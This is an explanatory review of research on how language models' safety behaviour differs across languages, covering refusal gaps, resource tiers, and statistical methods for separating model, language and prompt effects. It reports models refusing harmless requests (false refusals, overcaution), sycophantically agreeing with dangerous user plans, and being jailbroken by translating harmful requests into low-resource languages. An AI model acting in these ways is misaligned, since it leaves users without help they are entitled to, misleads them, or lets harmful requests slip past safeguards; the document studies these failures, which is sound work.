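# Differences between languages in the safety behaviour and expressed values of language models

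## How models learn to refuse, and what makes a language low-resource

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, some of which handle more than a hundred languages. A model may refuse a harmful request in English but help with it in Swahili or Sinhala, and it may answer the same moral or political question differently in different languages. These differences matter to people who use chatbots in languages other than English. They also matter to any government that wants a say in how the models behave, because most safety research covers only English and a good result there may not hold in other languages.

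### From web text to refusals

Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text in any language that appeared often enough. It uses the same set of numbers for English, Thai and Yoruba. Pretraining does not separate good uses of knowledge from bad ones, so a model fresh from this stage will continue an extremist pamphlet just as it would a chemistry lesson.

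Safety training comes afterwards, when developers use examples and feedback to teach the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Beyond English*, outline the general method behind ChatGPT. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's own answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) pushes the first model towards answers that the second one rates highly. This method trains helpfulness in general, and it becomes safety training when the sample requests include harmful ones and the approved answer to those is a refusal. Developers also have to teach the model to answer harmless requests, since a model that declined everything would be safe but useless. Declining a harmless request is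 therefore also an error, called a false refusal.

Models learn to refuse by generalising from examples, mostly in English, rather than by following a written rule. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that most safety-training methods were developed around English and depend on large annotated datasets, which do not exist for most of the world's languages. From a few thousand English refusals, a model might learn to decline requests with a certain meaning, in which case it should also refuse them when they are translated into Swahili. It might instead learn something narrower that depends partly on the English wording.

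Models seem to store some concepts in a form that different languages share, but the evidence is mixed on whether this holds for refusal. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) cites work on 14 languages in which the internal activity pattern that drives refusal looked roughly the same in each. It also cites work on four African languages in which the English refusal pattern survived only weakly, and other results in which internal patterns differed more the less training text a language had. The kind of training seems to matter as well. Training a model in one language to produce less abusive or less biased text tends to carry over to others, but training it to refuse carries over much less well, and there is no settled explanation for the difference.

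Lemofouet and colleagues name several likely causes of the poor carry-over of safety training between languages, including uneven pretraining and a shortage of human rankings from native speakers. These two causes probably interact. A model that could not read Khmer would be of little help to someone asking for something dangerous in Khmer. Harmful answers are more likely when pretraining has taught the model enough of a language to give a useful answer, but safety training in other languages only weakly affects its responses in that language.

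### Resource tiers

Researchers therefore classify languages by how much training text exists for them, which they usually estimate from Common Crawl's web archive. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies about two billion web pages roughly once a month and gives the archive away. By its own figures, 64% of large language models were trained on its data. Software detects the main language of each page, and a language's share of the pages determines its tier. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

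Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sort 23 languages into three resource tiers. The high tier contains English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The medium tier contains Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian, and the low tier contains Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

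"Low-resource" does not mean "small". The figures below, which Lai and colleagues compiled in 2023, count both first- and second-language speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,452 | 45.9% | High |
| Dutch | 30 | 2.06% | High |
| Greek | 13 | 0.59% | Medium |
| Hindi | 602 | 0.16% | Medium |
| Bengali | 272 | 0.093% | Low |
| Burmese | 33 | 0.013% | Low |
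| Swahili | 71 | 0.008% | Low |

Dutch has a twentieth as many speakers as Hindi but thirteen times Hindi's share of the archive. English has about 6,000 times Swahili's share. Lai and colleagues put Swahili in their fourth tier, "extremely low", for languages with less than 0.01% of the archive.

The boundaries between tiers are conventions that vary between studies and over time. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes that no universal cut-off exists, and applies the 0.1% line to websites instead of crawled pages. This choice affects a language's share. Persian, for example, has 1.3% of websites in that study's table but only 0.66% of Common Crawl in the 2023 figures. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) counts Korean and Danish as high-resource, where a three-tier study would put Korean in the middle. On the more recent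 crawl that Yoo and colleagues used, Bengali has moved up to the medium tier and Indonesian to the high tier. Two studies of "low-resource languages" may therefore cover rather different sets of languages. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) describes a rival scale that runs from 0 to 5 and counts labelled data as well as raw text, though it too hides differences in subject and style.

A bigger weakness is that Common Crawl is only a stand-in for how much of each language went into a particular model, which developers rarely publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, one of which is the mix of languages in the training text. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed nothing on any of the five items about the properties of their data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only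 its size. IBM published its language mix, and Writer, a firm that sells models to businesses, may have done so, since it earned one point beyond the one for size. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to avoid disclosing information about training data in general.

The archive's percentages can mislead in particular cases. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was probably trained on more Chinese than the percentages suggest. The percentages also don't measure quality. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), web text in languages with fewer resources is more often pornographic or nonsensical, and the clean text that remains tends to come from a few sources such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records. Nor do the percentages show how many safety-training examples a developer wrote in a language, which could be none even for a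 language in the top tier.

### What it means to be consistent

A model is consistent across languages if it behaves the same way when requests in different languages mean the same thing. Both "behaves the same way" and "mean the same thing" need careful definition.

A sentence and its translation do not always mean the same thing. In South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western ways, so translating a sentence containing it word for word may turn an offensive remark into a harmless one, or the reverse. A model that then treats the two versions differently is not being inconsistent, because the translation has changed the request.

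Whether a model shows "the same behaviour" in two languages has to be judged request by request, though the wording of its responses can differ. Suppose a model refuses 80 out of 100 harmful requests in English and 80 of the same 100 in Thai. If the 20 it answers in English are all different from the 20 it answers in Thai, it has treated 40 requests inconsistently despite the equal refusal rates. Consistency is not good in itself, because a model that helped with every harmful request in every language would be perfectly consistent.

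Three aspects of a model's behaviour can differ between languages, and a model may be consistent in one but not another. The most obvious is whether it refuses. For example, if a gardener asks how to get rid of slugs, the model might suggest beer traps and copper tape in Danish but give a false refusal in Khmer, saying that it cannot help anyone harm animals.

A model can make the same decision to answer or refuse in two languages and still respond better in one of them. For example, a cook might ask in English and in Yoruba how to prepare dried kidney beans, which are poisonous when undercooked. In English, the model explains that the beans need soaking and a hard boil of at least ten minutes. In Yoruba, it gives a friendly reply that praises beans as a source of protein but doesn't mention boiling. Refusals also vary in quality. One may explain the problem and suggest a safer source of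 help, while another may be a single garbled line.

The remaining aspect is the judgement that an answer expresses. For example, a user might ask in English and in Hindi whether to take a good job abroad or stay near ageing parents. The model might reply fluently in both languages but favour taking the job in one and staying near the parents in the other. Neither reply is an error, since the question has no correct answer, but the priorities they express differ.

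Studies that record only whether a reply was harmful can confuse a refusal with a poor answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested AI models that answer harmful requests with the help of a retrieved web page. In four smaller models, the average rate of harmful output fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. A separate check of the harmless replies found that the models failed to produce a usable answer more often in the lower-resource languages, but did not refuse more often. A more capable model might not fail in this way.

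### English in safety research

Safety research, which is supposed to catch the faults of training, also leans towards English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology, for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". They labelled each paper's topic and languages by hand and removed the 28% that were unrelated to the safety of language models. Where two people labelled the same papers, their agreement averaged between 0.80 and 0.96 on scales where 1 is perfect.

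In 2020 the review found six papers on English alone and one that covered any other language. By 2024 the counts were 118 and 35. Yong and colleagues describe this as a widening gap, and the difference did grow from 5 papers to 83. However, the English-only share stayed between 73% and 86% in every year and was 77% in 2024, so research on other languages has grown about as fast as the field without catching up.

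Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Most other languages appeared only in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper alongside some thirty others, which leaves little room to examine what is particular to each. The imbalance was greatest in work on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on attempts to get round safeguards, the two topics closest to refusal. Every paper on other languages named the language it studied, but 50.6% of the English-only papers did not, so a reader could easily mistake their findings about English for findings about language models in general.

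The survey leaves out the big machine-learning conferences, where Yong and colleagues expected less variety of language, so the true imbalance may be worse. But the search would also have missed a study of hate speech in Bengali if its abstract never used the word "safety", and omissions like that would make the imbalance look worse than it is. The later review by Lemofouet and colleagues drew on a wider range of sources and still found fewer safety tests for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions.

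Yong and colleagues looked at 24 models near the top of a popular public ranking whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models had broad multilingual support, but developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language for only five.

Some of the review's recommendations would take little effort. Authors already enter the languages they studied when they submit a paper to these conferences, and the organisers could make that field public. They could also set up special tracks and shared tasks on multilingual safety. The review recommends that developers test languages beyond those they trained on, include the mixed and informal writing that people use, and warn users about languages in which the model has had no safety training. For training data, it suggests that linguists, anthropologists and native speakers help to write the principles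 a model uses to generate its own examples, because translated English data often misses harms specific to a culture.

It also recommends that researchers report a model's score in its worst language alongside its average, and it reanalyses an earlier study of ten languages to show why. The version of ChatGPT available at the time had a higher average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2 out of 100) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

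## The refusal gap between languages

The refusal gap is the difference between a model's refusal rates for the same harmful requests in two languages. If a model declines 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and 60 of their Hausa translations, the gap is 30 percentage points. Some researchers count harmful answers instead of refusals. The two counts agree only when nearly every response is either a refusal or a harmful answer, and often many responses are neither.

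### Counting harmful and harmless requests separately

A high refusal rate for harmful requests is not enough to show that a model is safe in a language, because a model that understood nothing and refused every request would score 100%. Testing harmless requests as well would identify such a model, because it would refuse those too.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, before any extra training in Hausa, a model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful requests in the language. However, a machine judge (a language model that labels another model's responses) rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. Its Hausa was too weak for it to write harmful answers or most harmless ones. If a developer improved the model's Hausa, the refusal rate might fall, and anyone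 looking only at that rate would think the model had become less safe.

Weak language skills can make a model look safer in another language than in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101, a model built to cover many languages, gave harmful answers 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English, but it scored only 0.28 out of 1 for understanding the Yoruba requests. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost the same way in all three languages.

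Many responses are neither refusals nor harmful answers. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, gave three models 280 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. A machine judge decided separately whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The last column below assumes that no response was both.

| Language | Refused (%) | Harmful (%) | Neither (%) |
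|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

In Hindi, the models refused slightly more often than in English but also gave harmful answers slightly more often, so whether Hindi looks safer than English depends on which of the two is counted. In Gujarati and Kannada, both counts suggest a real loss of safety.

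The "neither" group includes some odd replies, such as one model's remarks about the region's silk and sandalwood when a user asked in Kannada for help with an online scam. The group is bigger in English than in Hindi or Marathi, so Shukla and colleagues' own figures don't support their treatment of it as a sign that safety breaks down outside English. They also infer that a model that replies off topic has failed to detect the harm. Aziz and colleagues examined that question directly in their 23-language study.

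### How large the gap is

The gap drew wide attention after *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered many harmful requests in low-resource languages that it refused in English. The study's often-quoted figure of 79% counts a request as successful if GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in any of four languages. The highest rate in a single language was 53%, in Zulu, and the average across the four was 35%, compared with under 1% in English.

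A much smaller study found large gaps in a newer model. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Faruna attributes this order to the amount of training text in each language. But with only 14 requests, one response changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points, so each West African language differs from the next by only one or two responses.

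The comparison with English has bigger problems. Faruna wrote blunt requests in English but presented those in the other languages as folklore, historical drama or cultural research, so the gap combines the effects of language and presentation. Faruna reports that Gemini also refused most requests presented this way in English, but gives no figures. The software that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer. It also counted any response of under 20 words as a likely refusal, so it could miss short harmful answers. The study documents harmful answers in all four languages, but it is weak evidence of how much more common they are in those languages than in English.

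Faruna also proposes a measure of the share of English refusals that disappears in another language:

1 − (refusal rate in the other language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, which is the refusal gap of 55 percentage points. Its figures for the other three languages contain the same error.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) made a fairer comparison by using the same requests in every language. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave between five and eight unsafe answers per language, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%).

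The paper contrasts this result with the 79% for GPT-4 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training may explain the difference. However, 9.3% is an average over five languages, while 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four. Counted the same way, Llama's rate would be between 11% and 47%, depending on how often it failed on the same requests in different languages. The two studies also used different models and different requests, so comparing them can't show how much the training helped.

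Rates of harmful answers differ at least as much between models as between languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested open models, which anyone can download, in up to 59 languages. Alibaba's Qwen-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss gave harmful answers to under 1% of harmful requests in each of English, Albanian, Amharic and Bengali. Olmo-32B gave them to 4.1% in English, 15.6% in Bengali and 17.6% in Albanian. Apertus-70B went from 4.3% in English to 20.6% in Bulgarian. Its rate was only 9.0% in Amharic, which has far less text online than Bulgarian, but that figure is unreliable because the model got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic requests and left few responses to score. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations did worse in English than in other languages.

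An average over many models can hide this variety, because one very unsafe model can raise the average for a language in which most models do no worse. *Lumen-bench* (2026) avoided this by comparing each of 30 models with itself on tasks that involved using software tools, in English and other languages. It tested whether a typical model broke the rules more often outside English. The result depended on the language and on the instructions the models had received, and the paper concludes that the gap is "not uniformly supported". The tasks were originally written in Portuguese, so bad translation can't explain the result for that language, though it may have affected the others.

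Most of these figures come from small open models or from versions that developers have since replaced, but the leading developers accept that the problem exists. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, cites a joint test by several governments as part of the evidence that safety training can degrade outside English. According to the brief, the effect is strongest in lower-resource languages and in requests that mix languages. Developers' own reports could supply figures on the newest models, but few of those that Yong and colleagues reviewed in 2025 described multilingual safety testing.

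### Safe in English, unsafe in translation

The widest range of languages comes from Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, who tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each model, Migone took the requests that had received a safe answer in English and counted how many received an unsafe answer in translation. The average across languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model. This measure is a conditional probability:

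P(unsafe in language L | safe in English)

The vertical bar means "given that". The condition excludes requests that a model already handles badly in English, which would otherwise count against the other language.

Migone has a professional interest in the subject as vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to the company, which sells multilingual data and testing to AI developers (Welo Data, 2026). Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same set of tests. Commercial software translated the requests, people checked a sample of the translations, and an automatic grader labelled more than 210,000 responses. The share of unsafe responses was higher in the low-resource languages than in English, by less than six percentage points in some models and by as much as 25 in others.

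Those increases are smaller than the conditional figures, partly because the conditional measure counts every response that goes from safe to unsafe and ignores those that go the other way. It also counts changes that have nothing to do with language. Models' output is usually partly random, so the same request may get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next.

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of giving an unsafe answer to any request, in any language. Out of 1,000 requests in English, it answers about 900 safely. When it receives those 900 in Swahili, it gives unsafe answers to about 90, so it scores 10% on the conditional measure even though language has no effect. It would also give about 90 unsafe answers if it received the 900 in English again. Subtracting the score for this second English run from the Swahili score therefore gives the effect of language, which is zero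 in this example.

It would be easier to subtract the model's overall rate of unsafe answers in English, but this can be badly wrong. Imagine a model that always gives an unsafe answer to 100 of the 1,000 requests and never to the other 900. Its overall rate is still 10%, but a second English run on the 900 would produce no unsafe answers at all. In general, suppose that the chance of an unsafe answer averages *m* across requests and has variance *v*, which is larger when the chance differs more from one request to another. The expected score for the second English run is then:

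*m* − *v* / (1 − *m*)

The score is 10% in the first example, where *v* is 0, and 0 in the second, where *v* is 0.09. Most real models probably fall somewhere in between, and researchers can find out where only by doing the second run. If they have turned off the randomness, a second run would repeat the first, and they would need to reword the English requests instead.

Counting only the requests that a model answers safely in English also makes it hard to rank models, because each model is scored on a different set of requests. Suppose that model A answers 5 of 100 requests unsafely in English and model B answers 40 unsafely. In Swahili, each model answers 45 unsafely, including all those it answered unsafely in English. Model A's score is 40 out of 95, or 42%, while model B's is 5 out of 60, or 8%. Model B looks far safer, although it does just as badly in Swahili and much worse in English.

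Migone found that rankings of real models are similarly fragile. Three versions of the conditional measure, all meant to estimate the same quantity, ranked nine of the ten models differently when applied to the same responses. A government or company choosing between these models should not rely on the ranking from any one version.

The pattern across languages is somewhat steadier, with the risk concentrated in broadly the same language families for all ten models. Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher for the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families (the latter includes Yoruba and Zulu) than for low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate for those Indo-European languages were 20%, the rate for the other two families would be roughly 29–32%. A language's usual word order made no meaningful difference. However, Migone warns that the ranking of families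 is hard to separate from translation quality, since garbled text was also more of a problem in some families than in others.

### Agreeing with dangerous or hateful ideas

A model can also do harm by agreeing with someone. If a user says they plan to stop taking prescribed insulin, for example, there may be no harmful request to refuse, but praising the plan could be deadly.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. The prompts covered 33 topics, from technology to illegal activities. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, instead of having the model write its own. They then calculated which reply the model was more likely to produce, averaging the log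 probability of each word or word fragment so that a longer reply would not score lower merely because of its length. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scored higher.

Every model was more sycophantic in the five languages that barely feature in this kind of training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages. But Sarvam-M was no more sycophantic in a middle group of languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in the high-resource group. This suggests that training in particular languages reduces sycophancy in those languages but not in others.

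The models were no more careful on safety-critical topics than on neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap between the high-resource languages and the five least-covered languages was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. In those five languages, several models preferred the agreeing reply for more than 70% of safety-critical prompts.

Shah and colleagues used fixed replies so that garbled writing would not distort the results. But a model that can barely process Lao still has to favour one of the two replies, and it may favour the one with more predictable wording. That might be the agreeing reply, because it repeats more of the user's words. The results for the least-covered languages may therefore reflect poor comprehension as well as a tendency to agree, and they don't show what the model would write to a Lao speaker.

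In July 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2026), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published its own *Lost in Translation*, a comparison of the answers chatbots give users in English and Persian. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, each one ten times in each language. All four chatbots were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English.

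One question described US behaviour with a common Persian insult that means "Jewlike". Gemini's English answers consistently called the term antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly treated the question as one about international relations. Grok's English answers said there was no credible evidence that Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", but one of its Persian answers denied the claim only "in the strictest sense".

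The Persian answers were also less informative. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. Gemini's Persian answers to one question described American involvement in the war as a future possibility, although the fighting had begun weeks earlier.

The ADL read the answers for recurring themes but did not calculate how often each fault occurred, so its report doesn't show how large the difference is. It worked from machine translations of the Persian answers, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them, so some of the softer language could have come from the translation. The number of responses is also unclear, because the stated design would produce 640 and the ADL reports 800. The findings about missing links and outdated information are more reliable because they don't depend on the exact wording.

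### Refusing harmless questions

A model may keep refusing harmful requests in another language but still serve its users worse. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small models in English and 11 other languages. The tests included 250 harmless requests that look dangerous at first glance, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

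Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4% of these harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages, while its refusal rate for harmful requests barely changed. People writing in the other languages would therefore meet two to four times as many false refusals, but the refusal gap alone would suggest that Qwen treats all the languages much the same. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English but only 69.5% in Turkish.

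A model can be too cautious in any language. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that, in tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss almost never gave a harmful answer but refused 32–45% of harmless requests.

Tests translated from English are also likely to miss questions that people ask in their own countries. A family in Nepal might want to know how to slaughter a goat for a festival, an ordinary question there that an English-speaking test writer might never think of. *IndicSafe* (2026) comes closer to such cases by testing ten models on 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, with content drawn from the region's cultures. Of the responses, 50.5% were safe, 18.7% were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and 12.4% were ambiguous. Claude Sonnet refused 27% of the prompts, and 49.5% of Qwen's responses were unsafe.

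*IndicSafe* interprets the refusals as a sign of excessive caution. However, the overall refusal rate combines prompts that a model should refuse with those it should answer, so it can't show how often the models refuse ordinary local questions. Measuring that would require harmless questions written by native speakers, along with careful English versions. If a model refuses a question in both Nepali and English, the cause is the subject rather than the language.

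## Telling a weak model from a hard language or a hard prompt

A failure rate can have several causes at once. If a model gives harmful answers to 27% of requests in Swahili, its developer may have done little safety training in that language. But Swahili may also be hard for every model, or translation may have changed the meaning of a few requests. These causes need different remedies, since retraining the model won't correct a bad translation.

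### A method from school tests

Schools have a similar problem. If pupils in one country do badly in an international maths test, they may know less maths, or the questions may have been harder in their language. Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for such tests, estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question (or "item") together. Its simplest form is:

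P(correct) = σ(θ − *b*)

Here θ is the pupil's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the pupil has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* likewise defines difficulty as the ability at which half of respondents answer correctly. The chance rises to 73% for a pupil one unit above the difficulty and to 95% for a pupil three units above.

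Many versions add a number called discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. When discrimination is high, nearly everyone whose ability is slightly above a question's difficulty gets the question right, and nearly everyone slightly below gets it wrong. The OECD uses both difficulty and discrimination in PISA, its international school tests.

A question can also be harder in one language for pupils of equal ability, perhaps because the translator chose a rarer word. Statisticians call this differential item functioning. The OECD uses the same statistical parameters for a question everywhere if they fit the data, and separate ones for particular countries and language groups if they don't. In rare cases it drops a group's answers to that question.

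### Splitting a failure rate into its causes

Zhang and colleagues, who found that 22 of 61 model configurations did worse in English, adapted this method to safety. A language model takes the place of the pupil, a harmful request takes the place of the question, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. Their formula is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
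|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety | Model |
| δ | The model's extra strength in the language, or weakness if negative | Model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder the language makes prompts in general | Language |
| τ | The prompt-specific gap: extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
| α | Discrimination: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

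δ, γ and τ are all set to zero for English. This makes θ a measure of the model's safety in English, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as independent of language, and δ is any departure from θ in another language.

In an invented example, α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −2. In English, the difference inside the brackets is 1 − (−2) = 3, so the chance of a safe response is 95%. If δ = −0.5, γ = 0.5 and τ = 1 in another language, the difference is (1 − 0.5) − (−2 + 0.5 + 1) = 1, and the chance falls to 73%.

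Any values of γ, τ and δ for which γ + τ − δ = 2 would give the same 73%, but the right response depends on which of the three is responsible.

| δ | γ | τ | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | This model is weak in the language | Train this model in the language |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | Every model struggles with the language | Produce more text and safety data in the language for all developers |
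| 0 | 0 | 2 | Every model struggles with this request in the language | Check the translation, then train models on the topic |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | All of these, to different degrees | Some of each |

You have to compare responses to tell whether a failure comes from the model, the language or the prompt. If other models handle the same request well in the same language, for example, the problem probably lies with the model that failed.

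Even a full set of comparisons cannot fully separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every prompt's τ in that language would leave every probability unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for 40 "anchor" prompts whose relative difficulty seemed to change little between languages, and kept their τ close to zero. They tested this selection on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. When half of the prompts had gaps like those in the real data, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong. The share rose to 60%, worse than choosing at random, when half of the prompts had gaps that all made them more dangerous. If translation made most prompts more dangerous, the method could wrongly attribute this to the language itself.

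Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ would also change nothing. If no developer had done any safety training in Javanese, the responses alone could not show whether Javanese was a hard language or all the models were weak in it. The split between γ and δ therefore depends on the statistical assumptions.

The formula also assumes that each prompt has the same α in every language. If α fell from 1 to 1/3 in the other language, the invented model's chance of a safe response would drop from 95% to 73%, even with δ, γ and τ all at zero. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give reason to doubt this assumption. They fitted similar formulas to 102 small models' answers to maths problems in 11 languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages was 0.53 for the problems' order of difficulty, but only 0.19 for their order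 of discrimination (α).

Maths problems are not harmful requests, but Zhang and colleagues' own checks support the same conclusion. For a typical prompt outside the anchor set, in 5.6 of the nine other languages, the difference from English depended on how safe the model was, as it would if α changed with the language. For anchor prompts, the figure was 3.0. Some estimates of τ may therefore reflect a change in discrimination as well as extra difficulty.

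Dhar and colleagues also found that 48% of the maths problems they tested became significantly harder or easier relative to English, after allowing for the general difficulty of each language. The share was 63% in Swahili and Telugu. Large gaps between languages on particular prompts can therefore arise where safety training plays no part.

### What 1.9 million responses showed

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and classed them all as closed-source. They ran most of them at four levels of output randomness, which gave 61 configurations. The 315 requests came from MultiJail, a set of prompts written in English and translated into nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each configuration received each request ten times in each language, and a machine judge graded the roughly 1.9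 million responses.

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 configurations, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek. But these are not 22 independent cases, because changing the randomness setting barely altered a model's general safety. If we count each model once, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models, five of them Grok or DeepSeek models.

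The difference was large for Grok. Versions that answer without reasoning first gave harmful answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for versions that reason first.

Grok might have been safer in Bengali only because it understood Bengali less well. To check, Zhang and colleagues had another model sort Grok's responses into genuine replies and failures to understand the language. About 4% of the Javanese responses were failures, and excluding them raised the rate of harmful responses in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%. The rates in English, Swahili and Bengali changed even less, so obvious failures to understand the language do not explain the reversal.

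This check could still miss subtler misunderstandings, because it counted any reply that engaged with the request as genuine. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* used seven finer labels for harmless replies, separating refusals from misunderstandings, garbled text and answers too general to be useful. The difference between refusing and misunderstanding can matter even for strong models. In *RedVox* (2026), a test of models that process speech, OpenAI's GPT-realtime2 was the safest of eight systems, but 9.9% of its responses were safe only because it had misunderstood the request.

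Zhang and colleagues also sent only harmful requests, so a model could get a high θ by refusing everything. *TukaBench* (2026) included harmless prompts when it tested models in English and six African languages. The models often refused close to half of these prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. However, they gave a larger share of incoherent or off-target answers in the African languages, and many such answers would have counted as safe if the request had been harmful.

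In Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, the same model more often answered the same request safely on one run and unsafely on another, so a single test run is less informative. If a request has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe answer, one run misses the problem 80% of the time, while ten runs miss it about 11% of the time.

By the study's estimates, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Most prompts were therefore easier outside English, although the lowest-resource languages had the most exceptions. Grok makes up about a quarter of the configurations, so its high failure rate in English probably affects this result.

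Zhang and colleagues examined the 100 combinations of prompt and language with the highest τ to see which subjects had the largest gaps. The average τ was 4.02 for theft and 2.70 for weapons, compared with 2.17 for discrimination. The researchers suggest that models transfer concrete, physical ideas between languages less well than abstract ones.

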